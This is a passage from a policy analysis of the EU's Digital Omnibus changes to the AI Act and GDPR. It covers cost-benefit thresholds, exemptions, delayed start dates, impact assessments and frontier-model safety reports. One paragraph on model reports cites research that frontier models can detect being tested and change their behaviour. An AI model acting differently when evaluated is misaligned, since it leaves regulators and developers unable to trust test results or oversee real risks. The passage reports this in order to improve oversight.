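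The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, makes the most detailed criticism of these estimates in *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026). It argues that the Commission claimed to have done a cost-benefit analysis but counted only savings. Under the Commission's own guidance, the Better Regulation Toolbox, officials should also assess indirect costs and benefits, so that cutting costs does not also cut the benefits of a rule. Ending registration, for instance, could make it more expensive for authorities to find misclassified systems. If governments take over promoting AI literacy, they have to pay for it. Companies that had already prepared for the original August 2026 deadline may have to spend more to adjust.

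In its working document, the European Commission acknowledged that postponing the high-risk duties could delay their benefits for fundamental rights, so the Centre slightly overstates its criticism when it writes that the Commission considered no potential negative impacts. The Commission judged the postponement proportionate because applying the duties on time might be unworkable or extremely costly. But it did not estimate how much protection people would lose, so readers cannot check that judgement.

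The Commission argues that the changes were too targeted and technical to need a full impact assessment. According to the Jacques Delors Centre, it described them as "not prone to multiple policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". Niestadt notes that the Toolbox requires an assessment when the Commission expects major impacts or has a choice between policy options. This argument is convincing for some corrections, such as adding codes to classify assessment bodies, but much weaker for registration and literacy, because lawmakers found a middle option for both. The approaching deadline was a better reason to act quickly on the AI Act, but it did not apply to the GDPR. The Delors Centre wanted Parliament to commission its own assessment of the GDPR changes.

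A similar dispute over other EU laws reached the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In November 2025 she found maladministration in how the Commission prepared three proposals: an earlier omnibus on corporate sustainability, changes to farm policy, and laws against migrant smuggling. Her finding did not cover the digital package. According to the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals*, the Commission gave its departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability omnibus. It published the evidence for the farm proposal only after lawmakers had approved the changes.

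In those cases the Commission cited urgency to justify skipping impact assessments, whereas for the digital package it mainly argued that the changes were technical. It also published the digital working document on the same day as the proposals. The finding therefore does not show that the Commission broke its rules when it proposed the digital omnibus, although both disputes concern laws that it proposed without a full impact assessment.

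The European Ombudsman closed the three cases on 23 June 2026. In her *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026), she welcomed the Commission's promises to record and explain future exceptions, but found them too vague to judge. She was also unsure about a new category of "targeted initiatives", which change existing laws without significantly altering their objectives. The Commission describes the digital omnibus very similarly, so the rules for this category could determine how much evidence future omnibuses need.

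### How much harm each duty would have to prevent

The European Commission did not estimate benefits, but we can use its cost figures to calculate how much harm each duty would have to prevent to cover its cost. The table expresses this as a number of serious harms, each valued at €50,000. That value is invented, but it might represent a year's pay for someone a faulty hiring system wrongly rejects.

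| Duty | Estimated yearly cost | Average cost | €50,000 harms to prevent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering systems judged not high-risk | €148,500 | €100 per company | 3 |
| Filing duplicate incident reports, at 2024 levels | €294,800 | €220 per incident | 6 |
| Full instead of simplified documentation for small mid-caps | €2.5 million | €2,000 per company | 50 |
| High-risk duties without standards, extra cost only | €68–204 million | Not estimated | 1,360–4,080 |
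| Ensuring AI literacy | €222.75 million | €1,000 per company | 4,455 |
| Cookie banners on business sites that could drop them | €820 million | €400 per website | 16,400 |

Of the AI Act's requirements, registration has by far the lowest break-even threshold. It would pay for itself if one registration in 500 led an authority to a misclassified system and prevented a €50,000 harm. But registration is a supporting requirement, so someone has to read the entries. If two officials did so full-time, at €60,000 each, the register would have to prevent five or six such harms a year to break even. If nobody read the entries and publishing them deterred no one, registration would not be worth even its €148,500 cost.

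The AI literacy duty has to achieve far more to break even. Suppose half of the companies train their staff seriously because of the duty, and this training prevents a tenth of the harm their use of AI would otherwise cause. The duty would then break even only if companies' use of AI caused about €4.5 billion of harm a year, or €20,000 for each company that uses AI. If the duty cost each company €200 instead of €1,000, the threshold would fall to €4,000 per company. A better estimate of the cost would therefore be almost as useful as a study of whether the training works.

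For small mid-caps, the relevant benefit of full documentation is only the harm it prevents beyond what the simplified version would prevent. Similarly, a duplicate incident report has a benefit only if it helps a second authority do something it could not do with a copy of the first report.

The cookie banners in the table cost businesses about €2.40 a year for each of the EU's 337.5 million internet users. If dropping them also halved the time people spend on banners, the time saved would be worth about €5 more per user a year, using the Commission's lower value for leisure time. To justify keeping them, the banners would then have to give each user more than €7 worth of privacy protection a year. This is hard to test because the harm from tracking is spread over many people and has no agreed price.

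How much harm the high-risk duties must prevent to justify starting on time depends on what companies do during the delay. If they only postpone their spending, the harm prevented must exceed the extra €68–204 million a year. If the delay spares them a full year of costs, the duties would have to prevent €268–804 million of harm in that year, or €0.60–1.80 per EU resident.

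## Exemptions, definitions and delayed start dates

Every duty in the GDPR and most duties in the AI Act depend on a few threshold questions, such as whether the information is personal data, whether the AI system is high-risk and whether the start date has passed. If the answer to one is no, the organisation owes none of the duties that depend on it. Lawmakers can therefore switch off dozens of duties by changing one definition or date, without repealing any of them.

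Such a change pushes compliance (c in the formula benefit = H × c × e) towards zero for every duty at once, so effective safeguards disappear along with paperwork. The duties to report breaches and incidents also disappear, which makes any resulting harm harder to see. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, still apply.

### Personal data

The Commission's proposal on pseudonymised data would have worked this way. The Commission presented it as a clarification of case law from the EU's Court of Justice, which had ruled on such data in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. In that case the Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had given the consultancy Deloitte comments from a Spanish bank's former shareholders and creditors, with codes in place of names. The Court accepted that coded data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them. But the Board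 could identify the people who had commented, so it still had to tell them who would receive their data.

The dispute is mainly about what happens when one organisation passes coded data to another. The Court confirmed that if the recipient can identify the people concerned, the data are personal for both the provider and the recipient, according to PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections*. Under the Commission's wording, which appears in a Council draft of 21 May 2026, the data would be personal only for the recipient. For example, an analytics company might hold coded location histories that it cannot link to anyone and sell them to a broker that can. Both companies must follow the GDPR under the Court's approach, but the Commission's wording would let the analytics company sell the data without a legal basis and without telling anyone.

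The EDPB and EDPS (2026), the EU's two data protection authorities, objected that the change was "not in line with the Court's case law", and they were right about sales like this one.

The Commission had a better case for organisations that never pass the data on. A research lab with coded patient records cannot answer an access request from someone it cannot identify, so its duty to answer may well be paperwork. But a thief who steals the records might be able to identify the patients. Exempting the lab from particular duties, such as answering access requests, would keep its GDPR duties to secure the records and report a theft, while a change of definition that takes the lab outside the GDPR would remove those too.

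Member states disagreed about the definition of personal data. In comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), Austria welcomed keeping the existing definition, while Sweden wanted to keep discussing an updated one. The May draft replaced the Commission's wording with a request for the EDPB to explain when coding makes people unidentifiable to outsiders. It also left the organisation that codes the data responsible for showing that recipients cannot reverse the coding. *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026) reports that by September, governments were considering a rule that coded data are not personal for an organisation that cannot identify anyone.

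The October position keeps the general definition and treats coded data as personal again once they reach someone who can identify people. That closes most of the gap in the analytics example, but the lab may still have no security duty. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) had criticised the Council from the pro-reform side in June, for giving more power to interpret the rules to the regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary.

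### Later dates and existing systems

Lawmakers delayed the duties for high-risk AI but did not change the definition of high-risk. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had proposed these as the latest possible dates, with an earlier start if the standards were ready, but the final law fixes them.

The postponement also enlarges an exemption that can last much longer than the delay. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules for it start to apply is exempt from the AI Act, except for the bans, until its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council clarified that this exemption covers a whole type and model, so once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling the same design without new obligations. A CV-screening tool first sold in November 2027 could still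 be exempt in 2035. Under the old dates, it would have had to comply from its first sale.

The number of systems that stay exempt depends on what counts as a significant change. The Act's original preamble, in a copy from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, equates this with a "substantial modification". The Act defines that term as a change not foreseen in the initial conformity assessment that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. This definition is hard to apply to an exempt system, which may never have had a conformity assessment. Developers update AI software often, so many systems may lose the exemption within a few years. But the rule gives providers a reason to delay major redesigns, even those that would make a system safer.

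Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes. This deadline was in the original provision, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 111*. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the changes to the text, shows that the omnibus kept it. The omnibus delayed the start of the duties, so existing public-sector systems now have 32 months after the start to comply if they are in a listed area, and two years if they are in regulated products. Before the omnibus, listed systems had four years. Existing systems for private customers have no final deadline.

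### Are duties without standards paperwork?

One argument for the delay is that when duties take effect before the standards are finished, companies spend money on lawyers and paperwork instead of on better systems.

The standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, with a first deadline of April 2025. That month, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC expected the work to take much of 2025 and, for some standards, part of 2026 (Euronews, 2025). They adopted the first one, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. It took effect under the AI Act on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision on it (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). That was 41 months after the request. In a newsletter on the delay, Smith blames the committee's size and diversity and the lack of any established state of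 the art in some areas.

The new standard, EN 18286, covers only quality management, meaning how a provider organises and documents its work. It does not set how accurate or unbiased a system has to be, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that it "changes everything". In July 2026 the standards on risk management, logging, human oversight, bias, datasets and cybersecurity were still in development, according to a Luxembourg data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The first finished standard therefore supports the kind of procedural duty that, in Edelman's account, companies are especially likely to meet symbolically.

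Earlier delays suggest that missing standards make compliance more expensive, but not that they make it useless. Smith describes how EU law imposed cybersecurity duties on radio equipment before a suitable standard existed. Until one arrived in 2025, nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive assessment by an outside body instead of checking their own products. However, an outside assessment may protect users at least as well as a self-assessment.

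The case for waiting for standards is stronger for some duties than for others. A provider can hardly prove that its system is accurate enough if nobody has agreed how to measure accuracy, but it can keep logs or tell customers about known weaknesses without a standard. The deployer's duty to put a competent person in charge of a system depends even less on standards. Lawmakers postponed all of these duties together, although they could have started the ones that were ready.

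The member states' delay in setting up authorities is a better reason to expect paperwork, since a duty that nobody enforces may change little. Either problem could last beyond December 2027. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to legal effect. At that pace, CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt the remaining standards by early September 2027 for them to take effect before the duties start, and even then providers would have almost no time to use them. ACT (2026), a trade group, also warns that too few bodies are available to carry out outside assessments.

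### Machinery and safety components

The AI Act has two lists of product laws. The high-risk duties apply directly to products on the first list, such as medical devices and lifts. Most of the Act does not apply to products on the second list, such as cars and aircraft. Instead, the EU has to write matching requirements into those products' own laws. The omnibus moved machinery from the first list to the second.

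If the Commission writes equivalent requirements on time, manufacturers will have one set of rules instead of two, with little loss of protection. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on system design, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. They must apply by 2 August 2028, when the duties start for other products, so there need not be a gap. But if the Commission misses the deadline, the new machinery provisions do not bring the AI Act's duties back. The rules that the Commission must reflect also leave out the duties of deployers, such as a factory that uses an AI-controlled press. General workplace safety law still applies to the factory, but it was not written for AI.

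Lawmakers chose a more careful method for products still on the first list. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which AI Act duties can be limited because the product's own law already protects people equally well. It may do so only if overall protection does not fall. Duties that meet this test come close to the definition of paperwork, because a duty that merely repeats another can be removed without increasing harm.

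The omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component", which decides whether AI inside a product is high-risk. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software used solely for convenience, efficiency or better performance no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger people. For example, a program that shortens waiting times for a lift would not face the high-risk duties unless a fault in it could close the doors on a passenger.

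The exception for dangerous failures keeps most of the protection if companies apply it honestly. The provider determines the intended purpose and makes the first judgement about what could go wrong. A provider that gets this wrong will not carry out the risk assessment that might have revealed the mistake.

### Small mid-caps

Small mid-caps have fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover. The omnibus lets them use a simplified form for technical documentation, which assessment bodies must accept. It also gives them priority access to the EU-level sandbox, where companies test systems under supervision, and lowers their maximum fines, except those for using banned AI. For most breaches of the high-risk duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small mid-caps it is now the lower of the two, so a company with €150 million in turnover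 risks at most €4.5 million instead of €15 million.

Parliament and the Council justified this relief as a way to ease the burden on growing companies, which lose the advantages of small firms as soon as they pass the old size limit. They did not argue that small mid-caps cause less harm. In June 2026, negotiators agreed on a separate law, Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026), which extends other relief for small firms, including some under the GDPR, to small mid-caps.

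There is no good evidence on whether smaller companies' AI systems are more or less dangerous. Small providers may have fewer specialists to find faults, but a fault in a large provider's system may harm more customers. Headcount is a poor measure of how many people a system affects. A software company with 40 employees could sell a hiring tool to 500 employers that each receive 2,000 applications a year, affecting a million applications. A manufacturer with 5,000 employees that built its own hiring tool might affect only 20,000.

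Size is a better guide to burden, because part of the compliance cost is the same however many customers a company has. Estimates of that cost differ widely. According to ACT, Commission impact assessments cited during the debate on the omnibus put it in the hundreds of thousands of euros for one high-risk product. The Commission's 2021 assessment of the AI Act gave at most about €17,500, including verification, for a company that already follows standard procedures. The case for relief is much stronger if the higher figure is right, but relief could depend on the number of people affected as well as company size. Lawmakers already took this approach in the omnibus when they justified central supervision of the largest online platforms partly by the platforms' reach.

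### Using the dates and limits as experiments

The new dates and limits give similar systems different duties. This creates a natural experiment, in which the law rather than the researcher decides who faces a requirement. It is less reliable than a randomised trial, but could show whether the duties reduce harm.

| Comparison | What differs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses and AI in regulated products, December 2027 to August 2028 | Only the listed uses have high-risk duties | Eight months is short, and hiring tools and lifts cause different harms |
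| Systems first sold just before and just after a start date | Only the newer systems have the duties | Providers choose when to launch |
| Existing systems for public authorities and for private customers, before and after August 2030 | Only the public-sector systems have to comply | Public bodies may improve for other reasons |
| Providers just below and just above the small mid-cap limits | Form of documentation, maximum fines and sandbox access | Few companies, and several kinds of relief at once |

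The public-sector comparison looks the most promising. Suppose that in 2029 a fifth of existing hiring tools in both groups fail the same bias test, and that by 2031 the share has fallen to 12% among tools for public authorities and 17% among tools for private employers. The public tools improved by eight percentage points and the private tools, which were not subject to the duties, improved by three, so the estimated effect of the duties is five points. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have improved equally without the duties, which researchers can check by testing them several times before 2030.

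For launch dates, the check is whether an unusual number of systems reach the market in November 2027. If so, providers probably hurried to escape the duties, and the systems launched before and after the start date may differ in other ways.

Comparing companies just above and below the size limits would reveal only large effects. On the Commission's assumptions, about 519 small mid-caps develop high-risk AI, and few will be close to the upper limit. With 60 companies on each side, researchers could probably detect a difference if 50% of companies on one side and 75% on the other fixed a problem after testing. If the shares were 50% and 60%, they would need almost 400 companies on each side.

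All of these comparisons require the same data on covered and exempt systems. Official incident reports would make covered systems seem more dangerous simply because exempt providers do not have to file them. Researchers could instead send matched fictitious applications through hiring tools, run the same accuracy tests on both groups, or count successful complaints per thousand decisions. They would also need to know when each system was first sold, how its design has changed, how large the provider is and how many people the system affects.

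Data collection has to start before December 2027, because nobody can reconstruct a tool's earlier error rates once it has changed. The AI Act does not ensure this. The Commission must publish a review by 2 August 2028, the day the duties for AI in products begin. The review must give specific attention to authorities' resources, fines, standards and the number of companies entering the market, none of which measures harm. The Commission can require national authorities to supply information for the review, but they may have little on exempt systems, so the Commission would also have to pay for independent tests.

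## Risk assessments and technical documentation

For systems the rules do cover, much of the compliance work is writing documents. Whether these documents reduce harm depends largely on who reads them and when.

### What organisations have to write

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. Suppose a retail chain wants to use software to rank job applicants. It first describes which data the software will use and for what purpose. It then explains why it needs the software and why a less intrusive method would not work. It also identifies the risks to applicants, such as the software rejecting older people more often, and explains how it will address them. If the chain has a data protection officer, it must ask for that person's advice.

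Most DPIAs never have to leave the organisation. The GDPR does not require the chain to publish its assessment, and the chain must consult the regulator only if it concludes that a high risk would remain despite its precautions. The regulator then has eight weeks, or up to 14 in complex cases, to give written advice, and it can prohibit the processing. Typically, no consultation is required, and the only person who can act on the DPIA before launch is a manager who may already want the software.

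The AI Act also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. It covers how and how often the organisation will use a high-risk system, which groups the system could affect, what harm they could suffer, how staff will oversee it and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong. The deployer completes the assessment before first using the system and sends the results to the market surveillance authority, which does not have to approve them. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The retail chain would not have to do one for its hiring software. The duty has not started yet, so there are no mandatory assessments to judge it by.

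The provider's technical file is much longer. It describes the system's purpose and design, the origin of its training data, the provider's tests, the accuracy for different groups of people, the known limitations, the risk management process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale. The provider must complete the file before selling the system, keep it up to date and store it for ten years, and authorities can ask for it. An outside body reads the file before sale if the Act requires an outside assessment, but for most listed uses, including hiring, the provider checks its own system. The retail chain receives instructions for use, not the file.

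A technical file can influence the design if engineers write it while they build the system, but one that a consultant writes the week before launch can only help investigators later. That help may still be useful. After a complaint about age discrimination, for example, an inspector can use the file to check whether the provider tested for such discrimination and on which data. The test results matter far more for this purpose than the general description, so the simplified form for small mid-caps loses little if it keeps those results.

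### When an assessment has changed a product

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the large American technology companies in the EU, and it has twice held up a launch over a missing DPIA. In February 2020, Facebook postponed its dating service in Europe after the Commission complained that it had not received the assessment and sent inspectors to the company's Dublin office. The service started that October. In June 2023, Google delayed its chatbot Bard after the Commission said it had not seen a DPIA. Google launched Bard in the EU a month later, giving users more information and more control over their data.

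In both cases the company had not yet launched and faced a regulator that could cause it serious trouble. It is less clear whether writing the assessment taught either company anything. The regulator might have obtained the same changes by asking questions, although the legal duty gave it a reason to ask before launch. We can't tell from these cases, or from other enforcement records, how often assessments work, because a team that drops a feature after writing a DPIA leaves no public trace.

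An organisation can also complete an assessment and miss the main problem. South Wales Police wrote a DPIA for cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London found the DPIA deficient because it did not address officers' wide discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The court also found that the force had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The DPIA had not prevented either failing, but it gave the court a written record of what the force had considered.

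### Canada's published assessments

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the final results before they put an automated decision system into use. This requirement took effect in April 2019. Departments must also update the assessment on a schedule and when the system's functions or scope change.

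The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions on risk and 41 on measures to reduce it, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four impact levels, which determines the other safeguards that apply. At the two highest levels, for example, a human must make the final decision. The questionnaire is an exercise in reflection, but other safeguards also depend on it, so a wrong answer can remove one that should apply.

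A system with a raw risk score of 58% is in the third level. If the department claims at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk, the tool lowers the score by 15%. The system then drops to the second level, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. This rewards departments for taking precautions but also for overstating them, so someone else has to check the answers.

That check was weak for years. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* found that the directive did not specify when outside experts should review a system and did not require departments to release anything about completed reviews. It also found that the timing for releasing the assessment itself was unclear and depended mostly on ad hoc guidance. The government has since told departments to publish the expert review or a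 summary before using the system. A guide from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) sets out a process to make these reviews more consistent. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the head of a department can now delegate responsibility for the assessment only to a senior official, where previously they could choose anyone.

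Canadian departments were slow to start using the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a Globe and Mail report that only one assessment had been submitted, by the Treasury Board. Kaye (2024) reports in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* that by 2024 the users included the employment and transport agencies, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the federal police.

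Kaye also interviewed an immigration and refugee lawyer who reads the published assessments to understand how the immigration agency's software affects his clients, according to the version republished by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The software can influence whether someone may work legally or has to live apart from a spouse. His use of the assessments is a benefit of publication that a study of the departments alone would miss, but it does not show that any department made its software safer. Departments release only the final results, so readers cannot see whether an earlier version of the system scored worse. If departments also had to publish their first score and list what they changed afterwards, researchers could measure how often assessments led departments to change their systems.

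### Pollution planning laws

The best causal evidence on planning requirements comes from American factories. In the 1990s, 14 US states required manufacturing plants to review how they used toxic chemicals and write a plan for reducing them. The laws set no limits on pollution and did not require any particular technology. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compares changes in toxic releases at plants that had to plan with changes at plants that did not, using data on about 31,000 plants over several years.

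The plants with planning duties cut their toxic releases by nearly 60,000 pounds (27 tonnes) more than similar plants elsewhere, according to research by Bennear that Coglianese and Nash report in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*. The plants were also more likely to cut pollution at its source, for instance by using less of a chemical. The average difference in releases does not show how long the effect lasted. It may have faded, because companies are likely to find the cheapest improvements in their first plan and have fewer left to make later.

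Coglianese and Nash explain why requiring a plan might work without a limit on pollution. Some changes both save money and reduce pollution, but looking for them takes time, and managers may not expect to find enough to justify the search. Once the law requires them to search, they make the changes that save money. When reducing pollution requires a large investment, a plan alone gives them little reason to make it.

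The pollution data are incomplete because plants report their releases to a public federal database, the Toxics Release Inventory, only for chemicals they use above a certain amount. A plant that drops just below the threshold disappears from the data for that chemical, although it still pollutes. Such disappearances may account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts, which had one of the best-known planning laws, according to Stavins and Miller's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on the research project that produced Bennear's study. Plants in other states could drop below the threshold too, so Bennear's estimate need not be off by 40%. But if planning made plants more likely to do so, the data would exaggerate its benefit.

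A later study, *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011), largely avoided this problem. It followed almost 6,500 plants that had to report every year from 1988 to 2003, and counted only chemicals whose reporting rules stayed the same. Bui and Kapon found that state pollution-prevention programmes reduced a plant's yearly releases by 11–15% on average. They also separated out chemicals regulated by the Clean Air Act, which make up about half of all reported releases by weight and might have declined anyway. However, the programmes included technical advice, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for failing to report, so the result does not isolate the effect of planning.

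Other planning schemes achieved less. Coglianese and Nash describe a voluntary federal programme that more than 300 metal-finishing firms joined. The firms cut their pollution, but many of the improvements came before the programme began. In a survey of 3,200 factories, those that had adopted an environmental management system because their customers required it reported better energy use, recycling and spill control than factories without one, but did no better on other measures. Coglianese and Nash conclude that such schemes are worth using but too unreliable to be the main way of protecting the environment.

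### Would planning work as well for AI?

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that planning duties suit AI better than detailed rules do. AI systems differ so much and change so quickly that a regulator cannot specify the right precautions for all of them, whereas a developer can look for the risks of its own system. They also point to food safety, where illnesses fell after companies had to plan for hazards, though they warn that good results are never guaranteed. The model in Stavins and Miller's project supports part of their case. It suggests that planning duties are most likely to be cheaper than other rules when, as with AI, companies differ widely, the risk is hard to measure and its extent uncertain, and the regulator would need a lot of information to write detailed rules.

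Rules are hard to enforce when the risk is hard to measure. Bui and Kapon found that plants responded to filing fees and penalties only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. Large plants in every US state already had to publish their releases in pounds, so managers, neighbours and inspectors could see whether a plan had worked. Bennear measured the effect of planning on top of this public reporting. AI regulators lack comparable data. The AI Act does not, for example, require the provider of a hiring tool to publish how many applicants the tool wrongly rejects each year.

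The financial incentive differs too. A factory saves money by wasting less solvent. Some AI risks are similar, since an employer loses money when its software rejects good candidates, and planning might well lead it to fix that. But an advertising company that tracks people without a valid reason usually profits from it, and a plan will not change that. Bennear's study is therefore good evidence against the claim that planning duties are always paperwork, but we cannot use it to estimate how much harm a DPIA prevents. Planning duties are likely to prevent more harm where fixing the problem also benefits the company, or where an inspector can measure the result.

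### Safety frameworks and model reports

California and the EU have applied the planning approach to the developers of the most capable AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework that explains how they test whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as an attack that kills more than 50 people. The framework must also explain what they do when a model poses such a risk, how they protect the model from theft and who makes the decisions. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessment and the role of any outside testers.

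SB 53 requires these developers to follow their own frameworks, so a broken promise can be a violation. But the state does not set an acceptable level of risk and cannot reject a weak framework. A promise to withhold any model that passes a particular test is much easier to break than a promise to "consider appropriate measures," so the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to remove the specific commitments that would make a framework useful.

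The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the riskiest general-purpose models. Those who sign the safety chapter write a framework and give the AI Office a report on each model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. The public sees less than in California, because signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. But the AI Office can demand more information, and since August 2026 it has had the power to order changes to a model or restrict it.

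Deadlines are the easiest of developers' published commitments to check. In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would report publicly on the capabilities and risks of important new models. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's safety information about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. SB 53 requires a developer to publish the report no later than the release, so anyone can now spot such a gap by comparing the two dates.

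The content is harder to verify. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of overseeing AI and argues that publication helps most when the obstacle is secrecy. For example, US courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, but an ordinary statistician could evaluate it if the courts forced disclosure. Recent frontier models can detect that someone is testing them and change their behaviour, so a developer could publish its test results truthfully and readers would still underestimate the risk. Rost rated all six cases alone and presents the pattern as a hypothesis, partly because the most capable systems in the comparison also have the weakest institutions overseeing them.

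Model reports are still useful, but developers should explain in them how they checked whether the model recognised its tests, and regulators should later compare the reports' conclusions with how the model behaved in use. If a developer repeatedly judges a risk to be low and serious incidents follow, its next report deserves less trust.

### One EU list and one template

Each national data protection authority publishes its own list of processing that requires a DPIA, and may publish another of processing that does not. A company that offers the same app in ten countries has to check all ten countries' lists. In the data omnibus, the Commission proposed replacing the national lists with EU-wide ones and adding a common template and method for DPIAs. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) would prepare the lists, template and method, and the Commission would adopt them.

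Without waiting for the law, the EDPB adopted a draft of the template in March 2026 and invited comments until 9 June, according to EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026). CADE's *The European Data Protection Board introduces template* (2026) notes that the template is not mandatory. But the EDPB expects every national authority to adopt it after the consultation, either as the only template or as the model for a national one. So many organisations will probably treat it as compulsory.

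The lists could save more effort than a shorter form. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a DPIA takes 60 hours at €40 an hour, or €2,400, and that one in 50 leads to a change that prevents €50,000 of harm. The average benefit is then €1,000, which is less than the cost. Halving the form to 30 hours cuts the cost to €1,200, which is still more than the benefit. If better lists limited the duty to processing where one DPIA in ten led to such a change, the average benefit would be €5,000, more than the cost of even the long form. But a list could exempt a use that later turns out to be harmful, so the EDPB would have to revise the lists often, particularly for AI.

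A common template would make assessments comparable. A regulator with 500 DPIAs for hiring software could sort them by the data they cover and inspect the outliers. The Brussels research group d.pia.lab (2026), which specialises in impact assessments, welcomed the draft as a step towards more structured and consistent practice. A template may also help small organisations that do not know where to begin.

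Standard questions also make it easier to copy standard answers. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 online tools that help companies work out their duties under the AI Act. They entered six example systems, including software for screening CVs, into the eight tools that use questionnaires. The 48 resulting reports often restated the law instead of recommending specific steps or naming who should take them. Overall, the 12 tools covered risk classification better than fundamental rights assessments, data governance and cybersecurity. The researchers warn that companies could gain a false sense of compliance. The study did not examine completed assessments, but a DPIA built from stock phrases would also lack specific detail.

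Box-ticking is a bigger problem in some parts of a template than in others. Regulators need standard answers to factual questions, such as which data a system uses, how many people it affects and when it will launch. The EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) starts with facts like these, including who is responsible and the planning, data and purposes of the processing. A drop-down menu is much less suitable for explaining why a risk is acceptable. A short explanation specific to the system is more useful than a long list of risks that could apply to any software.

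### Which parts are worth keeping

The documents differ most in who sees them and when.

| Document | Who sees it before launch | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| DPIA | The organisation; the regulator only if a high risk remains | Nothing, unless the organisation chooses to publish |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | The authority receives the results but does not approve them | A summary for most public bodies |
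| Technical file | The provider; an outside body for some systems | Nothing |
| Canadian assessment | The department; outside experts for all but the lowest impact level | The final results |
| SB 53 model report | The developer | The report, with some redactions |
| EU code model report | The AI Office, usually by the time of release | A summary where needed |

Timing matters most, since an assessment written after the contract is signed will rarely lead anyone to cancel it. Regulators can easily check the timing by requiring the dates of the assessment and of the decision to buy or launch. The Irish cases suggest that assessments also help more when the person reading them can delay a launch. That person could be a regulator, or perhaps a senior official who will take the blame for a failure. A data protection officer whose advice the company can ignore is a weaker check. Publishing assessments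 is more useful when outsiders have a reason to read them closely, as the Canadian lawyer does, and less useful for details that would help an attacker.

The evidence for these features comes mainly from individual cases, so it is much weaker than Bennear's evidence that planning can work. The case for cutting repeated or generic content is stronger. A public hospital that has described its software in a DPIA gains nothing by describing it again in a fundamental rights assessment, and the AI Act already lets it build on the DPIA. Summaries of the law and generic lists of risks can also be cut, since they would be the same for any system.

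Regulators could test the rest when they introduce the EU template. They could randomly assign half of the organisations in a trial to the full form and half to a short one that asks for the two dates, the main risks and what the organisation changed as a result. Inspectors would check the answers against the systems. If one form led to changes in 10% of systems and the other in 20%, a trial with about 200 organisations in each group would probably detect the difference.

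## Public registers, notices and consent banners

Rules on registers, privacy notices, cookie banners and AI labels require organisations to tell outsiders what they are doing, whereas most of the documents in the previous section stay internal. Registers are mainly for regulators, researchers and journalists, while notices, banners and labels are for individual users. There is good evidence that people ignore long notices. Intermediaries, such as journalists or browser makers, can use the information on their behalf, but this helps people less reliably than is commonly thought.

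### Registering systems judged not high-risk

A provider can exempt a system in a listed high-risk area if it meets one of four conditions, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing material for a human to assess. Software that converts CVs into a common format might qualify, but software that profiles applicants never does. The provider decides whether its own system qualifies, but must document its reasons and register the system before selling it.

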